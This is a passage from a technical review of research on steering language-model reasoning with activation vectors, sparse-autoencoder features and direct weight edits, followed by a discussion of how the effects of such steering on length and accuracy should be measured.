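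Sinii and colleagues trained vectors one layer at a time to see what each one does. In Qwen, the best single vectors were in the middle layers and reached an average of about 40%. A vector at the last layer alone reached 29.4%, about half the gain from full training. Like the last-layer features in SAE-Steering, this vector can only shift the next token's logits. It made the word "To" more likely, and nearly all of its effect was on the first token of the response.

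The vector acts at every token, but its effect is concentrated at the start because raising a token's odds matters only if the token was already plausible. Suppose the vector adds 2 to the logit of "To", multiplying its odds by about 7.4. At the start of a response, where "To" might have a probability of 20%, this raises it to 65%. In the middle of an equation, where it might have a probability of 0.01%, this raises it only to about 0.07%. Worked solutions in textbooks often begin with "To", so this opening may lead the model to write one.

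Sinii and colleagues confirmed this by removing the vector and adding "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points under both greedy decoding and sampling, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector also disturbs later tokens.

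A word like "To" contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain must come from skill the model already had. This gain also makes other results on base models harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues measured 68.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 without any intervention, while Sinii and colleagues measured 52.2% with greedy decoding. If the set-up can change a base model's score by 16 points, an 8-point gain from amplified neurons could as easily come from a better way of writing solutions as from better reasoning.

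Vectors at the other layers do more than change the opening word. The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer works mainly through the final MLP and leaves the attention patterns almost unchanged. Besides "To", it favours symbols that start a new line or a code comment, and words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may make the model less likely to finish too early. The mechanism in the middle layers, where single vectors work best, is still unclear.

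The full sets of vectors partly transfer between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it gets from its own vectors. The figure was 55% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen family, so some of the directions evidently survive further training. However, vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen made the instruction-tuned model worse.

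### A conversational feature that doubled accuracy

The largest gain from amplifying a single feature comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes that reasoning models work well because their traces resemble a discussion among people with different views, or a "society of thought". To test whether conversational behaviour improves reasoning, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on activations from layer 15 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

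For each feature, the researchers collected about 50 passages of ordinary text that activated it, and another language model judged how many came from conversations. They chose feature 30939, for which 65.7% of the passages were judged to be from conversations. It is active on tokens such as "Oh!", and the researchers describe it as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgment.

They tested it on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Without steering, the model solved 27.1% of 1,024 problems. Adding the feature's vector at every token with a strength of +10 raised this to 54.8%, and a strength of −10 lowered it to 23.8%. The gain of about 280 problems is far more than chance could produce.

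Kim and colleagues compared this feature with randomly selected conversational and non-conversational features, and it produced a much larger gain than either group. Random conversational features beat random non-conversational ones by only 4.2 percentage points, so an association with conversation explains little of the 27.7-point gain. The rest seems to come from something more specific to this feature. It could be close to the directions for backtracking and doubt, since "Oh!" and "Wait" both tend to introduce a change of mind.

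Countdown suits a vector with that effect because it is easy to check whether an expression reaches the target. Trying another combination therefore rarely does harm, and a model that searches longer before giving up will solve more problems. Steering added an average of 5.8 verifications and 0.9 backtracks per trace. The researchers accounted for trace length when they measured conversational behaviour, but they did not adjust the rise from 27.1% to 54.8% for it. Inserting "Wait" into unsteered traces until they were as long as the steered ones would show how much of the gain comes from continuing the search.

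They also fitted a statistical model to separate the feature's direct effect on accuracy from its indirect effect through verification, subgoals and similar behaviours. The indirect effect was 0.066 out of a total of 0.294, or about 22%. They attribute the rest to more effective exploration of possible solutions. But the "direct" effect is whatever the counted behaviours don't explain, so it could include longer search, fewer loops or a better answer format.

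### Steering towards correctness itself

If reflection and surprise help only because they lead to right answers, a vector that points towards correctness should help at least as much. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched for such a vector in a transformer with only 3 million parameters. They trained the model from scratch on ChainSearch, a version of Countdown with six numbers in which the model writes every move and marks each return to an earlier position with the word BACK.

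This format lets a program check whether the target can still be reached from each position. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 gives 450, and the target can't then be reached without going back. Multiplying 10 by 50 gives 500, and subtracting 75 gives the target. Nwadike and colleagues labelled each position by whether the target was still reachable and by whether the model's final answer was correct.

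By the end of the trace, linear probes for correctness scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one about 94% of the time. The researchers then built steering vectors from the probes, from differences of means, and by directly optimising a vector to make correct final answers more likely. They varied which attention heads, layers and tokens they steered, and how strongly.

None of these methods consistently improved accuracy. In tests on 256 problems, the difference-of-means vectors turned at most 5 wrong answers into right ones while turning 4 right answers into wrong ones. The best result for the optimised vectors was 5 answers improved and 3 worsened. Steering all 22 attention heads with the probe vectors improved 3 answers and worsened 7. Steering at several points in each trace changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors did change the length of the output and how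 often the model backtracked.

These tests could not have detected a small gain. With 5 answers improved and 4 worsened, the standard error of the net change is about √9, or 3 problems, which is 1.2 percentage points. The tests could easily miss a true gain of 1.5 points, about what SEAL achieved on MATH-500 with sampling, but they would have detected a gain as large as the one Kim and colleagues found.

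### Why one vector helps and another doesn't

Both Kim and Nwadike used forms of Countdown, so the game itself can't explain why one vector doubled accuracy and the other did nothing.

A more likely explanation is that the models differed in how much unused ability they had. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained on a wide range of text, and it may normally play Countdown far below its best. The ChainSearch model was trained only on this game, with examples that already showed when to search and when to go back, so it has no better habit for a vector to bring out. If amplification mainly draws out existing abilities, it should fail in such a model.

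The vectors also serve different purposes. Looking for more alternatives is useful on many problems, so adding the same vector each time can help. But the correct next move depends on the numbers the model has at that point, so no fixed vector can specify it. A direction that separates promising positions from hopeless ones may only represent the model's estimate of its position. Raising that estimate doesn't improve the position, and it could make the model less likely to backtrack when it should. The probes may also have partly detected the problem's difficulty, as Bulut found for larger models, and that information wouldn't help the model choose a move.

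Nwadike and colleagues argue that optimising a vector for correctness should produce any useful behaviour without further guidance. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors solely on reward for correct answers, and these did improve accuracy. That reward depended on complete attempts that the model had generated itself, so a vector could increase it by changing how the model worked. The optimised ChainSearch vectors were trained to make a valid final answer more probable, which gives less guidance about the search before it. The failure in ChainSearch therefore doesn't show that adding vectors can't improve correctness in general.

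A single direction may also be too inflexible. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) choose a different vector depending on the model's current activation. They took reasoning traces for 200 problems and found the points where the model was least certain how to start its next step. At each point they generated 32 possible next steps, and a language model judged which made progress. They subtracted the average activation of the unhelpful steps from that of each helpful step, then grouped the resulting vectors by the activation just before the step. During generation, their method acts only at uncertain points, where it finds the group closest to the current activation and adds a random vector from that group.

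On six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 49.1% to 53.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 65.9% to 69.7% for Qwen3-4B. Most of the gain came from three small competition sets, while MATH-500 scores rose by less than a point. Pass@4, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, also rose. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, it went from 70.0% to 83.3%, or four more problems out of 30. This doesn't show that the model gained a new ability, since it might have solved the same four problems without steering in 50 or 100 attempts.

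Two experiments would separate these explanations. Researchers could train vectors in the ChainSearch model by rewarding complete attempts, as Sinii and colleagues did. If those vectors also failed, it would probably be because the model has no unused ability. Researchers could also build correctness vectors for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and compare them with feature 30939 on the same Countdown problems. If the feature still doubled accuracy and the correctness vectors had no effect, the difference would come from what the vectors represent.

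## Writing the control into the weights

Most of the interventions described so far need software that changes the model's activations while it generates text. Changing the weights instead, as ThinkEdit did, lets the edited model run in ordinary software. A plain steering vector is even easier to build in. Many models have layers that add a fixed vector, called a bias, to their output. Adding αv to that bias has the same effect as steering with αv at every token.

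A fixed vector pushes equally hard at every token, but a push towards stopping is useful only once the model has its answer. Changing the weights can time the push better, because what a layer adds depends on its input. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* also found that weight changes built from the differences between fine-tuned weights often generalised further than activation steering. That work dealt with traits such as sycophancy, so the same may not hold for reasoning.

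### The halt vector

*The Halt Vector* describes how to turn a steering vector into a trained behaviour. The researchers worked with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, and collected eight traces for each of 83 problems. They kept the traces that led to a correct answer and split them into chunks. After each chunk, they prompted the model for its answer and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of the correct one. They counted the answer as settled once this probability reached 0.9 and stayed there. In 457 traces, there were activations on both sides of that point, and the halt vector is the difference of means:

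v = average over traces of [mean activation after the answer settles − mean activation before]

Both sides of the comparison come from the same trace, so the difficulty of the problem cancels out. An earlier version compared correct responses with incorrect ones, but that direction separated the two groups almost perfectly at layer 0, before the model had done any computation. It probably reflected the text of the problems, so the researchers discarded it. The halt vector is still confounded with position, because the activations after the answer settles always come later in the trace. The paper acknowledges that steering with it pushes the model towards whatever it does near the end of a trace.

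The researchers tested the vector at four layers on 64 problems. They expressed the steering strength as a percentage of the average activation length. Without steering, the median trace had 4,746 tokens and accuracy was 72%.

| Layer | Tokens at strength 10 | Accuracy | Tokens at strength 25 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 981 | 14% | 27 | 0% |
| 12 | 3,685 | 28% | 8,192 | 2% |
| 18 | 3,256 | 56% | 18 | 12% |
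| 24 | 4,619 | 72% | 3,180 | 61% |

Over strengths from −50 to 50, the correlation between strength and length was strongest at layer 18 of the four layers, at −0.82, and the researchers used that layer from then on. The choice looks less clear in the table, where layer 24 at strength 25 shortened traces by 33% with 61% accuracy, while layer 18 at strength 10 shortened them by 31% with 56% accuracy. With 64 problems, the accuracy gap is about three correct answers.

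At layer 18, setting the vector's strength to 25 made the typical trace end after 18 tokens, usually with a wrong answer. The vector can make the model stop, but it provides no information about when the model should stop.

### Training the model to steer itself

To set the timing, the researchers found each training problem's answer point, the earliest place in the trace where the model answers correctly if forced to answer. A deployed model can't use this point directly because finding it requires knowing the correct answer. The researchers therefore trained the model to behave as if steering had started there. They added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to the attention parts of layers 0 to 18, and left the later layers unchanged so that they would respond to the halt vector as before.

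The first training target was a higher projection of the activation onto the halt vector after the answer point. In the version that raised the projection most, traces became 43% longer, accuracy on the training problems fell from 81% to 57%, and the share of traces that ended fell from 95% to 61%.

A target for the activation's projection onto one direction leaves the rest of the activation free to change. Suppose the original activation is (1.5, 2) and the direction is (1, 0). Adding the direction once gives (2.5, 2). An activation of (2.5, −1) has the same projection, but later layers may respond to it very differently.

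The version that worked had a target for the whole activation:

h*(t) = h(t) + s(t)·c·u

Here h(t) is the original model's activation at token t, u is the halt vector scaled to length one, and c is a quarter of the average activation length. The schedule s(t) rises to 1 at the answer point and stays there. Training minimised the squared distance between the trained model's activation and h*(t), plus the ordinary next-token prediction loss. This shortened traces on the 24 training problems by 25%, with accuracy two points lower. When the schedule dropped back after the answer point, traces hardly got shorter, so the push has to continue past that point.

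The paper attributes the first target's failure to drift, meaning movement of the activation in directions other than the halt vector. Across the trained versions, those with more drift tended to have lower accuracy. But the successful version also drifted, moving activations 3.7 times as far in other directions as along the halt vector. For the projection targets, the ratio was at least 5.2. A whole-activation version that also trained the MLPs had a ratio of only 2.1, yet adding the MLPs made both accuracy and shortening worse. With a drift penalty added to the projection target, activations barely moved along the halt vector, so that test couldn't show whether drift caused the failure. The whole-activation target clearly works better, but the reason is still uncertain.

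The choice of direction matters. The researchers repeated the training with either a random direction of the same size or the "value axis", a direction related to confidence that they had built from a guessing game. On the training problems, the random direction lengthened traces by 10% and the value axis shortened them by 4%. On AMC competition problems, the changes were +3% and −2%, compared with −24% for the halt vector. Many steering studies leave out this kind of matched control, although this one used only one random direction.

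The next table shows the results on problems outside the training set, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The first row covers 100 problems chosen, like the training problems, because the model reached the answer well before it stopped.

| Problems | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Traces that never ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 84.5 → 83.5 | 6,617 → 5,014 | 7% → 2% |
| AMC | 81.3 → 82.2 | 6,280 → 4,760 | 11% → 2% |
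| AIME 2024 | 51.2 → 49.2 | 10,413 → 7,898 | 31% → 6% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8 → 38.5 | 10,808 → 8,376 | 38% → 9% |
| MATH-500 | 93.4 → 93.0 | 3,101 → 2,495 | 3% → 1% |

Traces became 20% to 24% shorter, and accuracy stayed within three points of the original. Much of the saving on hard problems may come from fixing termination failures. On AIME 2024, another 25% of traces now end before the limit. If these traces are of average length, they account for about 2,000 of the 2,500 tokens saved per problem. They are probably longer than average, which would make their true share lower. On MATH-500, the same calculation accounts for less than half of the saving, so the training also shortens traces that would have ended anyway.

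Accuracy on AIME 2024 did not rise when more traces finished. Either most of the newly finished traces gave wrong answers, or their correct answers only offset correct answers lost elsewhere.

The model also seems to adjust to the problem. Over the 100 similar problems, the correlation between the share of the original trace that came after the answer point and the share the trained model cut was 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.85. A simulated model that cut every trace by the same proportion scored 0.11. Loops may contribute to this correlation, since a looping trace has a lot to cut and gets much shorter once the loop ends. (Whether the reasoning after the answer point has any value is a separate matter.)

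The trained behaviour is fragile. When the researchers trained on 150 problems instead of 24 for the same number of passes, the saving on the similar problems shrank to 0.2%. The next-token loss still rewarded the model for reproducing its full original traces, and with more training this outweighed the halt vector. Averaging the weights of six adapters, each trained on a different set of 24 problems, kept the saving at about 25%. All these results come from one model, and the paper does not claim that the method shortens traces more efficiently than a well-tuned length penalty in reinforcement learning.

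### Training on steered text

A simpler approach is to steer the model, save what it writes, and train it on that text. *S3-CoT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to obtain short reasoning traces in the model's own style without a teacher model.

To build their vector, they made two prompts from each question, one asking for long reasoning and one asking for short reasoning. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged the difference within each pair over all the questions. The vector therefore comes from activations produced by an instruction about length, before the model does any reasoning.

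They then steered a block of layers towards shorter reasoning at three strengths, so each GSM8K training problem had solutions of several lengths. Steering too strongly or across too many layers made the output repetitive, and the right settings differed between models. They kept only solutions with correct answers. In a variant that needs no answer key, they kept a problem only if the model gave the same answer at every length. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this left 5,655 of 6,838 problems, and 99.9% of those answers were correct. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it left only 517.

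Fine-tuning paired the short solutions with one prompt and the model's original solutions with another, so a user can still choose between them. Training began with solutions at least 90% as long as the originals and gradually added shorter ones, because training directly on the shortest solutions had significantly lowered accuracy. The table gives results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from the version that checked answers.

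| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.3 → 91.2 | 1,710 → 1,182 | 31% |
| MATH | 92.3 → 92.0 | 4,261 → 2,833 | 34% |
| AMC23 | 90.8 → 90.8 | 6,224 → 5,716 | 8% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.1 → 51.1 | 14,061 → 12,218 | 13% |

The savings are smaller on the two competition sets, perhaps because all the training problems were grade-school arithmetic. Prompting the model to be efficient gave a similar average length (5,251 tokens, compared with 5,487 for S3-CoT), but average accuracy was about five points lower. The best reinforcement learning method in the comparison cut the average length from 6,564 tokens to 2,880 and lost only one point of accuracy.

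In the halt vector experiments, fine-tuning the model on its own traces, cut at the answer point, made new traces 15% longer instead of shorter. This may be because a cut-off trace is identical to the original until it stops, and the tokens involved in stopping made up only 0.34% of the training signal. A steered trace can differ from the original throughout, so many more of its tokens can teach the model to be brief.

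### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a looping model

Some edits to the weights don't require training. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, a problem its developers mention in its documentation. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small model better at mathematics by editing its weights directly.

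According to IT之家's Chinese news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra worked in a Python environment where it could inspect and change the weights. It could run practice problems through the model up to 50 times, but it could not use gradients, the calculations that ordinary training relies on. Astra found a direction associated with repetition in the MLP outputs of layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 weights there, about 0.016% of the total.

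With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, but that model's MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues conclude that such edits can remove an obstacle to an ability but don't necessarily create the ability.

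Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edited weights with the originals and found a simple pattern. In each of the two layers, Astra had changed the output weights of 64 neurons. If W holds those weights and u is a direction of length one, the new weights are

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Now let a be the list of the 64 neurons' values at some token. The neurons used to add Wa to the residual stream, and now they add

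W′a = Wa − 6(u·Wa)u

This is steering along u with a strength of −6(u·Wa), which depends on a and therefore on the text the model is processing. It is also the scaling operation with k = −5, applied only to what these neurons write. If they would have added 0.1 along u, they now subtract 0.5.

Before the edit, the neurons in layer 15 wrote an average of 0.098 along u in looping traces and 0.063 in finished ones. The edit therefore pushes against u with an average strength of about 0.59 in looping traces and 0.38 in finished ones, so it is stronger when the model loops but still substantial when it doesn't.

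Astra's success doesn't necessarily mean it understood the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) describes most of Astra's work, which took about eight hours and 28 runs of the model, as solving a linear program by trial and error. A linear program is a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints. Barry reports that solving the program directly takes a few minutes and changes an eighth as many weights.

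### Three fixed vectors in disguise

Syed also tested whether ordinary training could stop the loops. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model finished its reasoning on one or two of the 500 MATH-500 problems and scored 15.4%. Syed had the model solve training problems with its thinking mode off, placed the correct solutions between the start-of-thinking and end-of-thinking tokens, and trained the model on them. This training updated only the weights with the largest gradients.

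Changing 140 weights raised the score to 39.0%, and changing 1,398 raised it to 42.9%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised it to only 16.3%, but training 139,750 random weights, slightly more than Astra changed, raised it to 43.4%. Astra's edit is therefore not especially small for this problem, even though it covers a tiny share of the model.

The chosen weights were concentrated in four channels in the first three layers. A channel here is one of the numbers that an attention part computes before writing to the residual stream. These four were unusual because they hardly varied from token to token. One had an average of −2.688 and a standard deviation of only 0.067. Multiplying that channel by a changed column of weights adds almost the same vector at every token:

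added vector ≈ average value of the channel × change in its column

This lets training add a constant vector in a model whose linear layers have no bias terms. To test the idea, Syed trained only the four columns, calculated the resulting vector for each of the three layers, and added those vectors to the original model. On 96 problems, the model with the three fixed vectors scored 45.8%, the model with the edited columns scored 42.7%, and the original scored 11.5%. The match isn't exact, since the vectors ended 57 traces and the edit ended 69. The test also covers only the four-column edit. In the edit of 1,398 weights, the 510 weights outside these channels had a larger effect on their own than the 888 inside them.

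The constant push helps the model reach a finished solution, rather than making the end-of-thinking token more likely everywhere. In the original model's looping traces, the edit lowered that token's average log-probability. In 94% of the traces that the edited model finished, the original model also gave the token a probability above one half at the place where the edited model stopped. The original model would therefore usually stop at a finished solution too, but it rarely reaches one.

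### How much of the gain comes from finishing

Syed's edit made thinking mode usable, but the edited model could do little more with thinking on than the unedited model could with thinking off. On MATH-500, the unedited model scored 41.0% with thinking off, about the same as the edited models with thinking on. On GSM8K, it scored 55.5% with thinking off, and the model with the largest edit scored 56.1% with thinking on. This makes sense because the training examples were the model's thinking-off solutions with thinking tokens around them. On HumanEval, a programming test, the largest edit made the model finish fewer traces than before.

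Astra's edit gained 40 points over the looping model, but 7 over the 41.0% baseline with thinking turned off. In Syed's own run, the edited model scored 52.1%, 11 points above that baseline. These smaller gains are approximate because the decoding settings differ. Most of the 40-point gain comes from repairing a thinking mode that had performed much worse than not thinking.

Which edit scores higher also depends on the token limit. At 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and Syed's edit of 1,398 weights scored 39.5%. Astra's reached 27.5% at 16,384 tokens, so nearly half of its final score came from answers that needed more than 16,384 tokens. The next table breaks down the scores at 32,768 tokens. Its last row shows Astra's edit combined with a half-strength version of Syed's edit of 139,750 weights.

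| Edit | Reasoning ended | Correct when ended | Overall score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Syed, 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Astra and Syed combined | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

The overall score is the product of the two columns before it. Astra's edit gives the highest accuracy among finished answers, but that doesn't prove the edited model reasons best, since the problems it finishes are probably the easier ones.

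The combined model beats Astra's edit by 10 points while using about half the tokens. Syed chose the half-strength setting from three options using MATH-500 itself, which slightly favours that setting, but quarter strength also did well, with 59.8%. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the model's reasoning, while the weakened constant push makes the model stop when it has finished.

The second part of that explanation may be enough to account for the gain over Astra's edit. The combined model finished another 24% of the problems and got another 10% right. If the other results stayed the same, about 42% of the newly finished answers were correct, close to the model's accuracy with thinking off. A useful control would be to insert the end-of-thinking token into the traces that Astra's edit leaves unfinished and let the model answer. If that also raised the score to about 62%, the constant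 push would be adding little beyond getting the model to stop thinking.

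## How control over reasoning is measured

A steering result can look like a success or a failure depending on how researchers measure it. Even the token limit can determine which of two edits scores higher, as it did for Syed's and Astra's edits.

To show that a vector or component controls reasoning, researchers need several kinds of evidence. The behaviour should change gradually with steering strength, and a matched random control should have much less effect. The model should stay accurate and finish its outputs. The effect should also carry over to new tasks and other models. The halt vector experiments come closest to meeting these conditions, but they cover only one model.

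### Strength and random controls

Most studies test a steering vector at several strengths, because a test at one strength can't show whether its effect grows gradually or switches on abruptly. Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activation, so the strength setting affects both at once. For example, adding a vector that is as long as the activation and at right angles to it turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for setting the angle and the length separately. CREST's rotation of attention-head outputs, for instance, changes only the angle.

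An average can also hide effects in the wrong direction. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) cites studies in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a minority of examples. For example, if a vector shortens 70 traces by 400 tokens each and lengthens 30 others by 200 each, the average length still falls by 220 tokens.

The random control is easier to pass than it seems, because a random vector has little of its length along any given direction. In an 8-billion-parameter model, where activations typically have about 4,000 dimensions, that share is only about 1/64. Outperforming a random vector shows that the chosen direction matters, but other meaningful directions might work just as well.

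Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used stricter controls. They shuffled the worked examples in a prompt so that they no longer demonstrated the task, then added a vector to restore the right answer. They scored the vector's effect relative to the effect of copying in activations from an unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. In a Llama model translating English to Spanish, the task's own vector scored 0.82, while four other vectors of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model changing verbs to the past tense, the task's own vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, so it passed the usual comparison with a random vector. But three other vectors, one of them built for a different task, scored higher, between 0.61 and 0.67.

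### Outputs that never finish

Suppose that researchers steer a model towards longer reasoning and collect 100 outputs, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Eighty outputs finish at an average of 1,200 tokens, and 20 hit the limit. Without the failures, the average is 1,200. With them, it is

(80 × 1,200 + 20 × 2,048) / 100 ≈ 1,370

Neither 1,370 nor 1,200 is the average length the model would produce without a token limit. The 20 cut-off outputs would have continued, so 1,370 is too low. The 1,200 average covers only the outputs that finished, which probably come from easier problems. If the model also averaged 1,200 tokens without steering, the whole apparent increase in length would come from outputs that never reached an answer.

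### When accuracy counts as unchanged

*A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, warned that steering often degrades performance, and that many studies either don't measure the drop or measure it in ways that understate it. Even when researchers measure accuracy, they can draw the wrong conclusion from a small change.

Suppose that steering changes accuracy by −1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to +0.5. The interval contains zero, so the change is not statistically significant, and a paper might report that accuracy was maintained. But if the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of at most 2 points, the result would fail that test, because the interval includes losses of up to 2.5 points. The experiment was too small to show whether the true loss is within the limit.

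Most experiments on reasoning are too small in this sense. If steering changes the outcome on 10% of problems, half for better and half for worse, the standard error on 500 problems is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. The 95% interval extends 2.8 points on either side of the observed change, so a single run on MATH-500 could show no change and still fail a 2-point tolerance. Passing would take about 960 problems with no observed change, or about 3,800 with an observed loss of 1 point.

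### Length steering in compressed models

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) applied several of these checks to quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. They compared four instruction-tuned models at 16-bit precision with their 8-bit and 4-bit versions. None of the four is a reasoning model, but Bhandari and Wade used a fixed prompt to ask each one to reason step by step.

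Their length vector is the difference of means between verbose and terse responses to the same prompts. They scaled it to unit norm and added it at different strengths to one middle layer, at the last token position during generation. For each strength, they ran about ten prompts and took the median length of the successful outputs. They counted an output as a failure if it reached 2,048 tokens or repeated itself heavily, and their results also count empty outputs as failures. They repeated the procedure five times, each time with new prompts and a new vector.

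Lengthening worked gradually at first, with Qwen's median output rising from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose from 0 to 40. At higher strengths, outputs grew towards the limit, and eventually none finished. Shortening worked over a much narrower range. Outputs shrank by 12% to 30%, then suddenly became empty. The table shows the strengths at which each model remained reliable, and the fourth column gives these strengths divided by the model's average activation length.

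| Model | Activation length | Strengths with few failures | Relative to activation length | Most shortening before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | −40 to 40 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | −0.64 to 0.85 | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | −0.38 to 0.38 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | −200 to 200 | −0.50 to 0.50 | 12% |

The largest usable steering strength varies 50-fold between models, but only about sixfold when measured relative to activation length, so most of the variation comes from differences in activation length. In Qwen and Gemma, the greatest shortening came at strengths of −25 and −160, respectively. Both are well inside the reliable range, so stronger steering produced no further shortening even before the outputs collapsed.

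These limits may not apply to reasoning models, whose traces contain much more text that can be cut. Azizi and colleagues shortened these traces by one to two thirds with almost no loss of accuracy. But reasoning models can collapse too, as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did under the halt vector at layer 18.

### Measuring the cost at the same effect

The same steering strength α can have different effects in two versions of a model, so Bhandari and Wade compared accuracy at strengths that had the same effect. They found the length furthest from the unsteered length and set a target 30% to 50% of the way towards it. This did not work for length, because they recorded a length of zero when every output failed. Qwen's unsteered length was 203 tokens, which is much further from zero than from its longest steered length, 258, so the halfway target was about 100 tokens. A vector meant to lengthen outputs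 would reach that target only while the outputs were collapsing.

They corrected the rule by excluding any strength with a failure rate above 10%. The measured accuracy loss averaged 53 points where at least 30% of outputs near the chosen strength failed, compared with 8 points where fewer than 5% did.

With the corrected rule, lengthening lowered the 16-bit models' GSM8K accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points. The 8-bit Llama model's accuracy fell by 23 points, though the results varied widely between runs. These figures are rough because the researchers had measured accuracy around the strengths the original rule picked and had to estimate values in between. The accuracy test also stopped each answer at 512 tokens, so some of the loss could come from longer answers being cut off. For Qwen, the lengthening itself was small, at most about 30 extra tokens on the figures above. There are no accuracy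 results for shortening because no model reached even the lowest target before its outputs collapsed.

An accuracy test can also miss the damage from steering. Bhandari and Wade first planned to use MMLU, a multiple-choice test that they scored from a single prediction. Because they steered only the last position, the vector acted once per question, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength. When they steered every token, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. When a model writes hundreds of tokens, the vector acts hundreds of times, so a test with one-token answers can make steering look harmless.

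Quantization made little difference to length steering. The curves kept their shape, and the steering vectors stayed close to those from the 16-bit models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.989 for the 8-bit models and 0.945 for the 4-bit ones. Mistral was the exception, as its GSM8K accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5% in the 4-bit version before any steering.

The study uses a tolerance most clearly in its test of sentiment steering, which covered three of the models. Bhandari and Wade decided in advance to call two costs equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lay within 3 points of zero. The interval ran from −2.6 to +0.7 points for the 8-bit models, which meets this criterion, and from −6.7 to +3.3 for the 4-bit models, which is inconclusive. They don't treat either result as confirmation, because their original plan required more models and behaviours. The study also has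 no random control, so it shows how far the length vector can push a model but not whether the vector's direction matters.

### Vectors compared with prompts

A user who wants a shorter answer can ask for one, so prompting is the practical baseline for steering. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting and steering on Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models that Bhandari and Wade also used. One part of the benchmark tests whether steering can shorten solutions to MATH-500 problems. GPT-5.1 wrote 64 pairs of long and short solutions to other problems, with the same method and answer in each pair. The researchers averaged activations over each whole solution and used the averages to build steering vectors in several ways.

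The table shows the change in reasoning length, followed by accuracy in percent. Principal component methods use the direction along which the activations, or the differences within pairs, vary most. The attention-head method shifts the outputs of 48 heads selected using a probe.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0%, 80.6 | 0%, 50.6 | 0%, 48.4 |
| Prompt | −41.5%, 77.0 | −29.6%, 47.2 | −38.4%, 43.8 |
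| Difference of means | −3.2%, 81.8 | −19.3%, 30.6 | −1.0%, 48.4 |
| Principal component | −2.0%, 80.6 | −3.0%, 49.0 | −1.7%, 49.4 |
| Principal component of differences | −2.7%, 80.6 | −20.0%, 30.6 | −1.4%, 49.2 |
| Linear probe | −1.6%, 81.2 | −22.8%, 33.8 | −2.3%, 48.4 |
| Attention heads | +1.5%, 80.0 | +2.1%, 51.8 | −2.1%, 46.0 |

Prompting shortened reasoning by far the most in every model. The vectors either had almost no effect or, in three cases with Llama, shortened reasoning by about a fifth and lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 points. A sparse autoencoder feature, tested only in Gemma, shortened reasoning by 1%. Prompting lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 4.6 points, so it would also fail a tolerance of 2 points.

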